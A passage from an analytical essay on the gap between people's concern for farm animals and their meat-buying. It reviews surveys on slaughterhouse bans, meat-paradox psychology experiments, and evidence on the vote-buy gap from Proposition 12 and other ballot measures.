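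Half the respondents only had to answer, while the other half also had to explain their reasons. After Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to match the population, support for the ban was 20.4% in the first group (plausible range 11.0% to 34.7%) and 7.9% in the second (4.3% to 14.0%). Without weighting, the two figures were much closer, at 16.5% and 11.5%. The samples were too small to conclude that a moment's thought eliminates most of the support.

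A second survey that August and September gave a firmer estimate, with 2,698 people who all had to give reasons for their answers. It found that 15.7% supported the ban (plausible range 13.0% to 18.8%), 67.7% opposed it, and the rest did not know. Support was about twice as high as in the July group that answered the same question. Rethink Priorities suggests that the survey's other questions, about rat poison and animals, may have made people more sympathetic. Chance could also explain much of the difference, since the July group had only 350 people.

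These surveys differ in how they treat people without a view, so the right-hand column below counts only respondents who took a side.

| What respondents read | Support among everyone | Support among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|
| Short statement, 2017 | 43% | 47% |
| Short statement, 2019 (Dullaghan's count) | 26% | 42% |
| Statement with a promise to stop eating meat, 2019 (Dullaghan's count) | 18% | 24% |
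| Arguments on both sides, July 2022 | 20% | 25% |
| Arguments on both sides and a request for reasons, July 2022 | 8% | 9% |
| Arguments on both sides and a request for reasons, August–September 2022 | 16% | 19% |

Among people who take a side, more than four in ten agree with the short statement, and a quarter or fewer support the fuller versions. We can't tell from these surveys which bias accounts for the difference, because Rethink Priorities changed the definition, the arguments, the answer options and the way it recruited people all at once. People who tend to agree with any statement have nothing to agree with when the options are "support" and "oppose". People who want to express disgust at cruelty can do so by siding with the opponents, who also promise to prevent it.

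Anthis replied for the Sentience Institute that every wording influences the answers and none is objectively correct. He preferred simple wordings, partly because they match what readers imagine when they see a poll result. He also thought his registered predictions mattered more than explanations devised afterwards, since support had turned out higher than he expected.

In 2021 the Sentience Institute had also given respondents both sides of the argument, but Anthis thought its wording was much friendlier to a ban than the wording Rethink Priorities had used. The Institute told respondents that some people want to ban all animal farming and move to plant-based and cultured foods, to reduce harm to humans and animals, while others want to keep using animals to provide the meat that consumers are used to. Respondents placed themselves on a scale from 1 to 6, and the average was 4.12, which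 leans towards the ban.

Both wordings steer respondents. Rethink Priorities offered opponents three arguments, which were a right, low prices and the humaneness of current practices. Many critics of the industry would dispute the last. It offered supporters only the claim that killing animals is wrong, which implies that nearly everyone who answered was acting wrongly. The Sentience Institute offered opponents little argument beyond habit.

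But the two questions also describe different proposals, because only the second offers people something to replace the meat they would lose. That is closer to what Carol would face under abundance, so the 16% may be weak evidence of how she would vote once cultivated meat was cheap and good. The average of 4.12 is not enough to tell us either, because it does not show how many respondents were in favor, and none of them had tasted the replacement.

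The Rethink Priorities question seems the better guide to a vote held today, because meat companies would tell voters about their rights and their grocery bills. Dullaghan is more cautious. He thinks that because well-run surveys disagree so widely, advocates should test their particular policy with a variety of messages.

The support an advocacy group finds for a ban can also have little to do with animals. PETA's press release *Majority of Americans Want Slaughterhouses Shut Down, New Poll Reveals* presents slaughterhouses as COVID-19 hotspots. A person who wants to close a plant to stop an outbreak may have no objection to what happens there in a normal year.

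### Cruelty and meat

Polls on how farms treat animals produce much larger majorities. Faunalytics, a research group that works for animal advocates, surveyed 1,049 Americans in 2025, and between 71% and 85% disapproved of each common farming practice it asked about. Faunalytics' *Public Acceptability Of Standard U.S. Animal Agriculture Practices* puts opposition to battery cages, gestation crates, cramped barns and the killing of newborn male chicks at 82% to 85%.

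Opinion on labels is just as one-sided and has hardly changed. The Animal Welfare Institute, a campaigning charity, has commissioned five polls since 2013 on whether producers should be able to call meat "humanely raised" if they only meet the industry's minimum standards. In its *Survey of Consumer Attitudes About the Claim "Humanely Raised"* (2025), 83% of consumers said they should not, compared with 80% to 86% in the earlier polls.

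British polls have similar results. *Acceptability of Farming Practices*, a list of such polls, includes a 2020 YouGov poll commissioned by Compassion in World Farming and other campaign groups, in which 77% supported a complete ban on cages. In a 2025 poll by Humane World for Animals, 69% rejected farrowing crates, metal enclosures that confine a sow while she gives birth and nurses her piglets.

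Many of those who rejected the crates had only just learned what they were. According to *Awareness of factory farming*, 53% of respondents had not heard of farrowing crates before the survey, and another 19% knew little or nothing about them. At least 41% of respondents must therefore have rejected something they knew hardly anything about. Their dislike could still be sincere, since people can be shocked by a crate the first time they hear it described, but they have not yet considered what pork would cost without it.

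Animal advocates commissioned all of these polls and chose what to ask. The Center for a Livable Future at Johns Hopkins University, which was also worried about industrial farming, got more moderate results when it polled likely American voters (Medical Xpress, 2019). More than eight in ten were concerned about pollution, worker safety and health problems from large animal farms, and 57% wanted more oversight of them. Fewer than half (43%) favored a national ban on building new ones, while 38% opposed it.

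Other proposals to end factory farming have had similar support. About 45% of American adults backed Senator Cory Booker's plan to ban new large animal farms and phase out existing ones by 2040, according to Faunalytics' *Support For Animal Welfare As A Policy Priority*. Support for a ban on factory farming was 45% among Americans and 56% among Britons in Social Change Lab's *Knowledge and attitudes to factory farming practices in the UK and US*, a survey for the group Project Slingshot.

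Americans' support therefore falls as proposals demand more of them. More than 70% disapprove of particular practices, a little under half would ban factory farms or stop new ones, and about 16% would close slaughterhouses after reading arguments for and against it. The polls used different methods in different years, but the differences in support are large.

This pattern is some evidence against the skeptical reading of the gap. If respondents had only wanted to look kind, they could have backed the most drastic proposal as readily as the mildest. Instead, they seem less willing to support a proposal when the question makes clear what they would lose. A skeptic can reply that the arguments against the slaughterhouse ban also gave people a respectable reason to oppose it, so doing so no longer made them look unkind. Binding votes are a better test, and in those votes people have banned cages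 and crates even though the bans raised prices.

The size of the gap between endorsing an end to meat and giving it up depends on how many people really want to close slaughterhouses. Britton and Norwood cite an estimate that less than 7% of Americans are vegetarian or vegan. The gap is at least 36 percentage points if 43% want to close slaughterhouses, but it may be as small as 9 points if the true figure is nearer 16%. On this evidence, most people who eat meat are not acting against a considered belief that nobody should.

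The conflict between what people say and what they buy is mostly about cruelty. A large majority dislikes how farms ordinarily treat animals, but most people buy from those farms. Not all of them know it, since three-quarters of respondents in 2017 thought their own food usually came from animals treated humanely.

Better information might turn some of these buyers against the farms. Social Change Lab found that people who knew more about common farming practices opposed them more strongly. This does not prove learning the facts changed their minds, because people who already dislike factory farming may be more willing to read about it.

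## Experiments on how meat eaters handle the conflict

Psychologists use the term "meat paradox" for caring about animals while eating them. Their usual explanation of how people live with this conflict is cognitive dissonance, a theory Leon Festinger published in 1957. According to the theory, people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and they look for a way to end the discomfort.

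If buying chicken made Carol uncomfortable, she could decide that chickens hardly feel anything, avoid thinking about the bird, or stop eating it. Rothgerber (2014), in *Efforts to overcome vegetarian-induced dissonance among meat eaters*, lists eight such strategies, including telling oneself that one has little choice and believing that one has changed one's diet.

The hopeful reading of the attitude-behavior gap depends on why people use these strategies. Perhaps Carol plays down the minds of chickens because her concern for them would otherwise make it hard to enjoy eating them. But if she feels no conflict, she may have no hidden concern for them.

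### Playing down animals' minds

Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian (2010), in *The role of meat consumption in the denial of moral status*, randomly assigned people to eat dried beef or dried nuts, then asked them about animals. Those who ate beef felt less obliged to show concern for animals in general and judged a cow to have lower moral status. Eating beef affected their view of the cow's capacity to suffer only indirectly.

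The same psychologists then studied beliefs about animals' minds more closely. In *Don't Mind Meat?* (2012), Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues asked 71 Australian students to rate 32 animals and left out the eight who were vegetarian. The more of a mind the others saw in an animal, the less willing they were to eat it (a correlation of −0.42) and the more wrong they thought eating it would be (0.80). People may avoid eating animals that seem clever, so these correlations do not show that eating an animal makes people deny its mind.

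In their next study, Bastian and colleagues showed 66 meat-eating students pictures of a cow and a sheep standing in grass. The caption for the first animal said it would move to other paddocks and graze. After an unrelated task, the students saw the other animal, with a caption saying it would go to an abattoir and then to supermarkets as meat. They rated each animal from 1 to 7 on 15 mental capacities, such as pain, joy and planning. The grazing animal averaged 4.30 and the one bound for slaughter 4.08.

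A third study tested whether expecting to eat meat leads people to deny animals' minds. Bastian and colleagues recruited 128 students to sample food, and eight withdrew rather than agree to eat meat. The other 120 wrote an essay about how beef or lamb gets from the farm to the supermarket, with roast meat and apples on the table in front of them. Some expected to taste the meat, while others expected to taste an apple. Ratings of an animal's mind fell from 4.31 before the essay to 4.03 after it among those expecting meat, but hardly changed among those expecting an apple. Both groups had thought about where meat comes from, so the prospect of eating it seems to have caused the drop.

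Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, repeated the first two studies with 959 American meat eaters and got similar results, though learning that an animal would become meat lowered ratings slightly less than in the original. A reviewer for Peer Community in Registered Reports had worried that combining the studies in one survey would make participants think about animals as food too early, but the order of the studies made no difference. Jacobs and colleagues did not repeat the third study, so the most direct evidence about motive still comes from 120 students.

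Both teams always showed the grazing animal first, but two results count against the idea that people rated the second animal lower out of boredom. Bastian and colleagues also gave the questionnaire to 57 vegetarians, who rated the two animals the same. Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, varied the order with 311 Americans and still found a drop. In their second study, however, ratings fell clearly only when people saw a picture of the slaughter, and a written reminder had almost no effect.

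| Experiment | Who took part | Change in mind rating (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Bastian and colleagues, written reminder of slaughter | 66 meat eaters | −0.22 |
| Bastian and colleagues, written reminder of slaughter | 57 vegetarians | +0.01 |
| Bastian and colleagues, essay before eating meat | Part of a group of 120 | −0.28 |
| Bastian and colleagues, essay before eating an apple | The rest of the 120 | −0.02 |
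| Jacobs and colleagues, written reminder | 959 meat eaters | −0.15 |
| Tan and colleagues, picture of slaughter, first study | 311 meat eaters | −0.20 |
| Tan and colleagues, picture of slaughter, second study | 117 meat eaters | −0.18 |
| Tan and colleagues, written reminder, second study | 115 meat eaters | −0.04 |

These two drops in the table are close in points on the scale, but the published standardized effects differ more. Jacobs and colleagues report 0.30, and Tan and colleagues report 0.15 for their first study. The difference seems to come from how the effects were standardized. The 0.30 matches the drop divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, while the 0.15 matches the drop divided by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves.

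These effects are also small. The Americans in the replication still rated the mind of the animal bound for slaughter at 4.66 out of 7, above the midpoint of the scale. Beliefs about animals' minds also explain little about who eats meat. Jacobs and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45 between perceived mind and perceived edibility when they compared animals, but only −0.06 when they compared people. Meat eaters broadly agree that animals with more of a mind are less fit to eat, but people who generally see more mind in animals are only slightly less willing to eat them.

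Even the correlation across animals depends on which animals researchers choose. Jacobs and colleagues cite work by Possidónio and colleagues, who used mostly mammals and birds and found no link between how much mind people attribute to an animal and how edible they consider it.

### Whether guilt is the cause

People may rate a cow's mind lower after eating beef for reasons other than guilt. *The 'me' in meat* (Leach, Sutton and colleagues, 2021) gives two possible reasons. People may hate the thought of harm and play it down no matter who causes it. Or they may infer their attitudes from their behavior, so that someone who has just eaten beef concludes, when asked about cows, that she can't care about them very much.

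Leach and colleagues tested the guilt explanation with a self-affirmation exercise, in which people write about a value that matters to them. Earlier research suggested that this makes people feel more secure and so more willing to admit faults. If meat eaters play down the harm to protect their self-image, they should admit more of it after the exercise. In two experiments with 491 British meat eaters, those who did the exercise rated eating meat about 0.4 points more wrong on a seven-point scale than those who wrote about a value they thought unimportant.

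The effect then disappeared in a larger experiment that Leach and colleagues had registered in advance. Among 721 people, the difference was 0.07 points, which could easily be chance. The exercise did not change what people believed about animals' minds or suffering in any of the experiments. These results weaken the claim that guilt is the main cause, but they don't rule guilt out, since a few minutes of writing may do little for anyone's self-image.

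Thinking of an animal as food may be enough to make people believe it can suffer less. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, had 80 Americans read about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which lives in Papua New Guinea. Some read only general facts about it, and some learned that storms often knock it out of trees and kill it. Others learned that local people cook it, after hunting it or collecting it dead from the ground. Those who read that people ate it thought it could suffer less than the other participants did, whether or not anyone had killed it.

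None of these Americans had been to Papua New Guinea, so they had no reason to feel guilty about the kangaroo. Bratanova and colleagues suggest that the word "food" draws attention to flavor and tenderness and away from the animal's feelings. They expect guilt and categorization to work together in ordinary life.

The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a world with cheap cultivated meat. If Carol plays down chickens' minds out of guilt, her opinion of chickens could improve soon after she stops eating them. If she does so because she thinks of chickens as food, her opinion may not improve while her neighbors still roast them. Her grandchildren might grow up without seeing anyone eat a chicken, and could think of chickens differently from the start.

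### Hiding the animal and defending the meal

Shoppers seldom have to play down an animal's mind if nothing reminds them of the animal. *Meat eaters by dissociation* (Kunst and Hohle, 2016) reports five studies of how the presentation of meat affects people's willingness to eat it. Three dealt with processing and presentation and two with words, according to the University of Oslo's *The meat paradox*. When a menu offered "cow" and "pig" instead of "beef" and "pork", people were less willing to eat the meat and more willing to order a vegetarian dish.

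*Meat eaters by dissociation*, an entry in FORRT's catalog of replications, lists one successful replication, by Earle and colleagues in 2019. In two studies, people who saw images linking meat with the animal felt more empathy, distress and disgust, and were less willing to eat meat, than people who saw the meat alone.

These results are better evidence of hidden concern than the mind ratings are, because the word "pig" would not put off a diner who had no feelings about pigs. But in the menu study, disgust reduced willingness to eat meat as much as empathy did. Disgust can be mere squeamishness, which would not lead anyone to vote for larger cages. The studies also measured only what people said they were willing to eat, and someone put off by a menu in a survey may still order the pork at a restaurant.

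The meat industry, not the diner, does much of this hiding. *The Meat Paradox, Omnivore's Akrasia, and Animal Ethics* points out that marketers tend to avoid references to live animals and that meat products show few heads, eyes or traces of blood. Carol did not design the pack of thighs, so the fact that she doesn't think of a chicken when she picks it up is weak evidence that she is trying not to.

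Reminders of the animal made people less willing to eat meat in the menu study, but in Bastian and colleagues' work they made people play down the animal's mind. One possible reason for the difference is that the students awaiting roast beef had already agreed to eat it, and changing their opinion of the cow was easier than breaking their word. Someone reading a menu can still choose another dish. If that is right, people should play down animals' minds less often once every menu has an equally good alternative to meat.

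When people have to defend eating meat, most give similar reasons. According to *What's cooking?*, a study of recipe videos, the psychologist Melanie Joy identified three: that eating meat is natural, normal and necessary. Jared Piazza and colleagues added a fourth in 2015, that it is nice. "Natural" refers to human biology and history, "normal" to what other people do, "necessary" to health, and "nice" to taste.

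Leach and colleagues report that the more firmly people in Piazza's research held these beliefs, the less wrong they thought eating meat was. This correlation could arise because people use the beliefs to excuse a meal that troubles them, or because they thought all along that meat was healthy and harmless enough to eat.

If cultivated meat tasted good and supplied the same nutrients, people could no longer defend slaughter as necessary for health or for a nice dinner, but they may still use the other two reasons as an excuse. Eating farmed animals would remain normal until most people had switched. The claim that meat is natural could even gain force, because people could use it against meat from a factory vat.

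### Choosing not to know

Economists call it strategic ignorance when people avoid facts they would rather not know. In the best-known experiment, from 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang let people either take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the even split.

In another version, people saw their own payments but not the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to be worse or better for the stranger, and people could find out which for free by pressing a button. Nearly half did not press it. When the hidden payments were the same as in the original game, fewer than four in ten chose the even split.

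The groups were small, but later experiments, which Linh Vu and colleagues pooled in a 2023 meta-analysis, support the result. About 40% of participants avoided learning how their choice would affect others, and the share who acted generously was about 16 percentage points lower when people could avoid this information than when they had to see it.

People who cared only about money would have taken the $6 in both versions, and people who cared a lot about the stranger would have pressed the button. Many seem to fall in between, behaving fairly when they can't avoid knowing the consequences but not trying to learn them otherwise. They may have a conscience and avoid information that would trouble it, or they may only want to seem fair, to others or to themselves.

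The Dutch researchers Marleen Onwezen and Cor van der Weele applied the idea to meat in a 2016 paper. They argued from consumer surveys that some people who appear indifferent to farm animals ignore the subject because they are torn about it. If Carol is one of them, her silence about chickens means something different from that of a neighbor who has never thought about them, even though both buy the same thighs and neither reads about broiler sheds.

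In the original experiment, being fair cost people only a dollar, yet many chose to stay ignorant when they could. If substitutes cost slightly more than meat, that small saving may likewise be enough to keep shoppers from looking into how the meat was produced. Even if substitutes cost no more than meat, some shoppers might avoid the facts, because learning about broiler sheds would also mean learning what they had paid for over the past twenty years.

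### Would concern rise if people stopped eating meat?

The beef and nuts experiment supports only a modest version of the claim that replacing meat would raise people's concern for animals. The people who ate nuts were presumably mostly meat eaters too, so their answers show roughly how much concern meat eaters have between meals. Eating beef lowered concern below that level for at least a few minutes. Replacing meat would prevent those temporary drops, but it might not raise people's usual level of concern.

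The vegetarians whom Bastian and colleagues surveyed attributed more mind to the grazing animal than the meat eaters did, rating it 5.06 against 4.30. That difference of 0.76 points is more than three times the drop that a reminder of slaughter caused. Years of eating meat may have lowered the meat eaters' ratings by more than one reminder could, or the vegetarians may have given up meat because they already thought highly of animals. The vegetarians were also four years older on average, and the researchers found them near a vegetarian restaurant, so the groups probably differed in other ways.

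People who stopped eating meat for non-moral reasons are a better guide to Carol, who might switch to cultivated meat because it was cheap. Bastian and colleagues cite research in which people who became vegetarian for their health found meat less disgusting than moral vegetarians did. If giving up meat were enough to change how people feel about it, the two groups should have felt much the same. This evidence is about disgust at meat rather than concern for animals, but it suggests that a person's reasons for stopping matter.

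The strongest test would be to give randomly chosen meat eaters good substitutes for a year and compare their views of animals over that time with those of people who kept eating meat. Studies of people who chose their own diets can't separate the effects of a diet from whatever led people to choose it.

### How much discomfort do meat eaters feel?

The meat paradox is a sign of suppressed good values only if meat eaters feel some conflict, and there is little direct evidence that they do. In the food-tasting study, students about to eat roast meat were in a slightly worse mood than those about to eat an apple, but the difference could have been due to chance. Bastian and colleagues argue that playing down the animal's mind had already relieved the discomfort. As they expected, students who lowered their ratings of the animal's mind more felt less bad, though the correlation was weak (−0.19).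 Tan and colleagues found a similar correlation in their second study but no reliable one in their first.

The reply also makes the theory hard to refute, because an upset meat eater would show the conflict and a calm one would show that she had resolved it. Bastian and colleagues accept that many people feel no discomfort when they eat a steak. They suggest that after years of conflict, some people come to see farm animals as having less of a mind and more or less stop feeling the conflict. If so, a person's calm could come from concern that she has worn down over time, but it could just as well mean that she never had much concern.

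Many meat eaters hold views that barely conflict. In the first two experiments by Leach and colleagues, participants who had not affirmed an important value rated the minds of farm animals at about 5.2 out of 7 and their suffering in slaughterhouses at about 4.8, but the wrongness of eating meat at only 2.8. They already accepted that the animals could feel and suffer, and didn't think this made eating meat very wrong. *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye* similarly notes that meat eaters have a positive attitude to farm animals on average, though less positive than that of people who don't eat meat. A person can like cows and wish them well, yet still put eating beef ahead of a cow's life, without deceiving herself.

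Other people seem open to change when the conflict comes up. *What We Know about the Public's Level of Concern*, a review of research on farm animal welfare, describes American students who read that "animals should not suffer needlessly in the production of meat". Those who ate meat became more concerned about animals and more open to eating less meat. Being open to eating less is easier than doing it, and the trials that tracked what people ate belong with the evidence on reflection.

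Tan and colleagues tested whether people who care more about animals play down animals' minds more when they see a slaughter, as we would expect if concern for animals causes the discomfort. In their first study, neither empathy for animals nor a sense of solidarity with them predicted who did this. In the second, people more committed to eating meat played down animals' minds more.

This counts somewhat against the idea that meat eaters are hiding strong concern for animals, but it may partly reflect that Tan and colleagues studied only people who ate meat. Those who had cared most about animals may already have stopped. Among those who still eat meat, attachment to meat seems to predict denial of animals' minds better than concern for animals does. A substitute they liked as much as meat would remove their reason for the denial, even if their concern for animals stayed weak.

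## What people choose in votes that bind everyone

In November 2018, 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, a law against selling eggs from caged hens. Most of the eggs Californians bought that year came from caged hens, although cage-free eggs were available for about a dollar more per dozen. Economists call it the vote-buy gap when people vote to ban a product they keep buying.

The gap between how Californians voted and what they bought is a bigger problem for the skeptical reading than a poll result is. People can tell a pollster anything without consequence, but Proposition 12 became law and raised the price of eggs. If choices reveal values, then votes and purchases both count as evidence, and in California they conflicted.

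### Why someone might ban what she buys

Suppose Carol lives in a town of 1,000 people who each buy 25 dozen eggs a year, about as many as one hen lays. Cage-free eggs cost $1 more a dozen, so a person who switches pays $25 more a year and takes one hen out of a cage. Carol would pay 5 cents a year for each hen that lives outside a cage, whoever eats its eggs.

Switching alone: (1 × $0.05) − $25 = −$24.95

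Banning caged eggs: (1,000 × $0.05) − $25 = +$25

So she buys caged eggs and votes for the ban, with the same values both times. If everyone in town feels as she does, nobody buys cage-free eggs and the ban passes unanimously.

This is a public-good problem. People enjoy a public good whether or not they helped pay for it, just as Carol is glad about her neighbors' hens even when she pays nothing for them. Each person does best by leaving the cost to others, so nobody pays unless a law makes everyone pay at once.

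*Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) builds a model on this idea. In the model, a shopper switches only if her concern for one hen is worth the whole extra cost. A voter supports a ban if her concern for one hen is worth that cost divided by the number of people the ban covers. In Carol's town, the threshold is $25 for a shopper and 2.5 cents for a voter. In California, with 40 million people, the voter's threshold is below a ten-thousandth of a cent.

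The model explains the gap, but it implies that nearly anyone who cares about hens at all would vote for the ban, so a yes vote would show very little about how much the voter cares. It also assumes that concern grows in proportion to the number of hens, but few people would pay a thousand times as much to help a thousand times as many animals.

Conditional cooperation is another reason to prefer a law. Many people will do their share if others do theirs, but resent being among the few who do. In a 2001 experiment, Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked students how much they would put into a shared fund for each amount the others might put in. About half gave more as the others gave more, and a little under a third gave nothing no matter what the others gave.

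The two accounts differ about what happens without a law. If Carol is a conditional cooperator, she may switch once she sees half the town buying cage-free eggs. If she is only doing the sums above, her neighbors' purchases make no difference, because her own switch still frees one hen for $25.

But a single vote changes almost as little as a single purchase. If the ban would cost Carol $25 and she has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, voting yes adds only 0.0025 cents to her expected costs. She could vote yes because it feels good to side with the hens, which economists call expressive voting. The skeptic could then dismiss her vote along with her poll answer.

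### Voting and buying in the laboratory

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019) tested these explanations with real food and real money in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*. Lusk describes the design in a blog post, *Why don't we vote like we shop?* Participants first chose among a cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a more expensive one made with cage-free eggs, a snack without animal products, and nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the caged-egg cookie for their group. If the ban passed, they chose again from the remaining options.

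In the basic version, about 80% of the people who had picked the caged-egg cookie voted to ban it. This rules out the explanation that the people who vote for such bans are not the people who buy the eggs. Modern Farmer's *Voting One Way, Eating Another* (2013) reports that some in the egg industry had suspected voters were more sympathetic to animals than shoppers were. Few voters avoid eggs in any case, since WATTAgNet's *Do voters know the increased cost of cage-free eggs?* cites industry research in which 94% of American households bought them.

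Ignorance explained part of the gap. Shoppers may think they are already buying cage-free eggs. Three-quarters of Americans in the 2017 survey similarly thought their food usually came from animals treated humanely. But even when the experimenters made clear which cookie contained which eggs, the share voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the share buying the cage-free cookie.

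The explanations based on public goods and on expressive voting both fit the results poorly. Each implies a wider gap in larger groups, where a ban covers more eggs and a single vote matters less, but Paul and colleagues found a wider gap in the smaller groups.

This result is stronger evidence against expressive voting than against the public-good explanation. In a group of five, if each of the other four is equally likely to vote either way, they split evenly in 6 cases out of 16, so a participant's vote has a good chance of deciding whether she loses the cheap cookie. People still voted for the ban. The experiment was a weaker test of the public-good explanation because a cookie contains only a fraction of an egg. Fifty cookies spare hens very little more than five do, whereas a state law covers billions of eggs.

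The thesis that first reported the experiment, *Experiment on the Divergence in Consumer and Voting Behavior*, found no strong support for any of the explanations. Lusk is left with the possibility that people think as citizens when they vote, with more public-minded preferences than they have as consumers in the store. If so, it may be pointless to ask which preference is Carol's real one. Anyone predicting her choice would instead have to specify whether she will be voting or shopping.

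Some people also gave something up under the bans in the experiment. Depending on the version, 22% to 43% of those who had bought a cookie before the ban bought nothing after it.

A survey by three of the same economists found a much smaller group, close to 20%, who would vote for a law but donate nothing to the cause. *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money* (Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk, 2019) presented more than 3,500 people with hypothetical scenarios in which they could donate to a cause, support government action on it, or both. Most chose a mixture. The donations were imaginary, which probably made people more generous, so the true share who would vote but not donate may be higher.

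Some studies find hardly any gap. Vukina and colleagues describe Swedish research from 2007 in which people valued free-range eggs slightly differently as shoppers and as supporters of a ban, but the difference could have been due to chance. In a later survey on genetically modified food, most people's shopping and voting choices were consistent. Both studies relied on what people said they would do.

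### What Californians' votes were worth to them

Votes can show how much people were willing to give up. Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, compared votes on Proposition 12 in 19,061 California precincts with local egg prices and sales. He estimated from the sales that the typical shopper would pay an extra 11 cents for a cage-free dozen. Cage-free eggs actually cost an average of $1.06 more per dozen, so it is unsurprising that most people bought caged eggs.

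Woolley then asked whether people voted differently where the ban would cost them more. He found no difference at first, but shops may charge more for cage-free eggs in places where people like premium food and also sympathize with hens, which would hide the effect of cost. He therefore used price differences that arise from how supermarket chains stock all their stores, regardless of local taste. With that correction, each extra dollar of yearly cost reduced the odds of a yes vote among buyers of ordinary eggs by 6% or 7%.

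So at least some voters weighed the cost, which is hard to explain if they were only expressing a feeling. They had also heard that prices might rise. The official guide sent to every registered voter carried the heading "Consumer Prices Likely to Increase", and the *San Francisco Chronicle*, urging a no vote, reminded readers that egg prices had risen by 33% after an earlier law on hens. Californians had approved that law, Proposition 2, in 2008 with 63.5% of the vote. Ten years later, after living with it, they supported the stricter law almost as strongly. However, bird flu had also pushed up prices, and voters may not have blamed Proposition 2.

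Woolley estimates that Proposition 12 was worth about $20 a year to the median voter. About $2.60 of that was for the eggs she would eat herself, and $17 was for the change in living conditions for the hens that lay everyone else's eggs. He treats the $17 as an upper limit because it would include any pleasure people took in voting yes.

This figure can support either reading of the gap. The optimist can point out that shopping reveals only a small part of what people would give up for hens. The skeptic can reply that $17 a year is 33 cents a week to spare every hen that lays eggs for California. The amount seems to reflect the weak but real concern that Carol has under the hopeful reading.

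How many caged-egg buyers voted for the ban depends on how many people were already buying something better. Vukina and colleagues put the cage-free share at about 15% of eggs sold in 2018. Woolley, working from the same kind of supermarket data, puts it at 25%, and at 30% with other premium eggs. Suppose that shares of eggs match shares of voters, and that everyone who bought the better eggs voted yes. Then the share of the remaining voters who supported the ban was:

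With a 15% share: (62 − 15) / 85 ≈ 55%

With a 30% share: (63 − 30) / 70 ≈ 47%

(Vukina and colleagues count 62% in favor across the precincts they studied.) On the first estimate, most people who bought caged eggs voted to ban them. On the second, slightly fewer than half did, and the rest of the majority were people the law would cost nothing. Both shares are well below the 80% in the cookie experiment, where the cost was a few cents' worth of snack.

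The gap was wider in 2008. Lusk, in *Why don't people vote like they shop?*, puts cage-free eggs at only 5% to 10% of Californians' egg purchases that year. By the same arithmetic, about 60% of caged-egg buyers voted for Proposition 2. Cage-free eggs then cost about 56% more than ordinary ones in a national sample of supermarkets (Bovay and Sumner 2013).

The same comparison isn't possible for pork, though Proposition 12 also set a minimum space for breeding sows. Shops rarely told customers how a pig's mother had lived, so most people who bought ordinary pork weren't offered an alternative.

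The gap also appears on issues that don't involve animals. In 1976, 64% of Michigan's voters approved compulsory deposits on drink containers. According to Vukina and colleagues, less than 15% of the beer containers and less than 25% of the soft drink containers people bought at the time were returnable.

### Ballots on animals and climate

Voters have been less generous elsewhere. The table sets the two California laws beside other votes on farm animals and several on climate policy.

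| Question | Date | Share in favor | Likely cost to voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: give hens, sows and calves room to turn around | November 2008 | 63.5%, passed | Eggs dearer by a predicted 9% to 20% |
| Massachusetts: end tight cages and crates, including for food from other states | November 2016 | 77%, passed | Somewhat dearer eggs and pork |
| California: ban the sale of eggs from caged hens, with space rules for pork and veal | November 2018 | 63%, passed | About $1 a dozen for people who bought caged eggs |
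| Switzerland: end factory farming by raising all farms and imports to organic standards over 25 years | September 2022 | 37%, failed | Dearer meat, eggs and milk |
| Sioux Falls, South Dakota: allow no new slaughterhouses in the city | November 2022 | 48%, failed | A planned pork plant and its jobs |
| Denver: close slaughterhouses in the city | November 2024 | About 36%, failed | One lamb plant with about 160 workers |
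| Sonoma County, California: phase out large animal farms | November 2024 | About 15%, failed | Local farms and jobs |
| Washington State: charge a fee on carbon emissions | November 2018 | 43%, failed | Dearer gasoline and heating |
| Switzerland: CO2 Act, with higher charges on fuel and flights | June 2021 | 48%, failed | Dearer driving, heating and flying |
| Switzerland: reach net zero by 2050, with subsidies for cleaner heating and industry | June 2023 | 59%, passed | Public spending, but no new taxes |
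| Washington State: repeal the state's carbon market | November 2024 | 38%, failed | None, as repeal promised cheaper fuel |
| Switzerland: bring the economy within environmental limits in ten years | February 2025 | 30%, failed | Large changes in consumption |

At first glance, voters pass cheap reforms and reject drastic bans. The cage laws kept eggs and bacon on sale at slightly higher prices. The Swiss farming initiative would have changed nearly all the animal products people ate, in a country that had already eliminated battery cages. The two Swiss climate laws also fit this pattern, since voters narrowly rejected the one that would have charged them for fuel and flights, then approved the one that paid them to replace their boilers.

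But cost to shoppers can't explain why Denver voters rejected, by a wide margin, a measure that would have closed one lamb plant. Nearly all of the city's meat came from elsewhere, so closing the plant would have made almost no difference to what people there paid for it. Going by the cage votes, a measure that cost shoppers so little should have passed. Cost can't explain the Sonoma County vote either, since residents could have kept buying chicken and milk from other counties.

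These votes probably depended on who would bear the burden. Cage-free eggs cost millions of people a little more each, while a closure takes away the livelihoods of workers and farmers whom voters may know. A vote in Berkeley, California, supports this explanation. Berkeley had no large animal farms to close, and its voters approved a ban on them in the same month that Sonoma's voters rejected one.

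Voters may also have seen little benefit in closing the Denver plant, because other plants could have slaughtered the lambs. Someone who cared about lambs therefore had less reason to vote yes than someone who cared about hens had in California. So Denver's 36% can't be taken as the true share of people who would end slaughter, although it falls between the highest and lowest poll results on slaughterhouses. Sioux Falls is even weaker evidence. The campaign there was largely about smell, water and traffic, and the measure exempted the city's existing pork plant. Many of the 48% may have had no objection to slaughter elsewhere.

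Washington's 2024 vote is the clearest exception to the rule that people reject costly measures. Voters kept a carbon market that had already raised gasoline prices, six years after rejecting a carbon fee that would have had much the same effect. Caution about change may explain both results. People who are unsure often vote to keep things as they are, which by 2024 meant keeping the carbon price.

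### Money, jobs and wording

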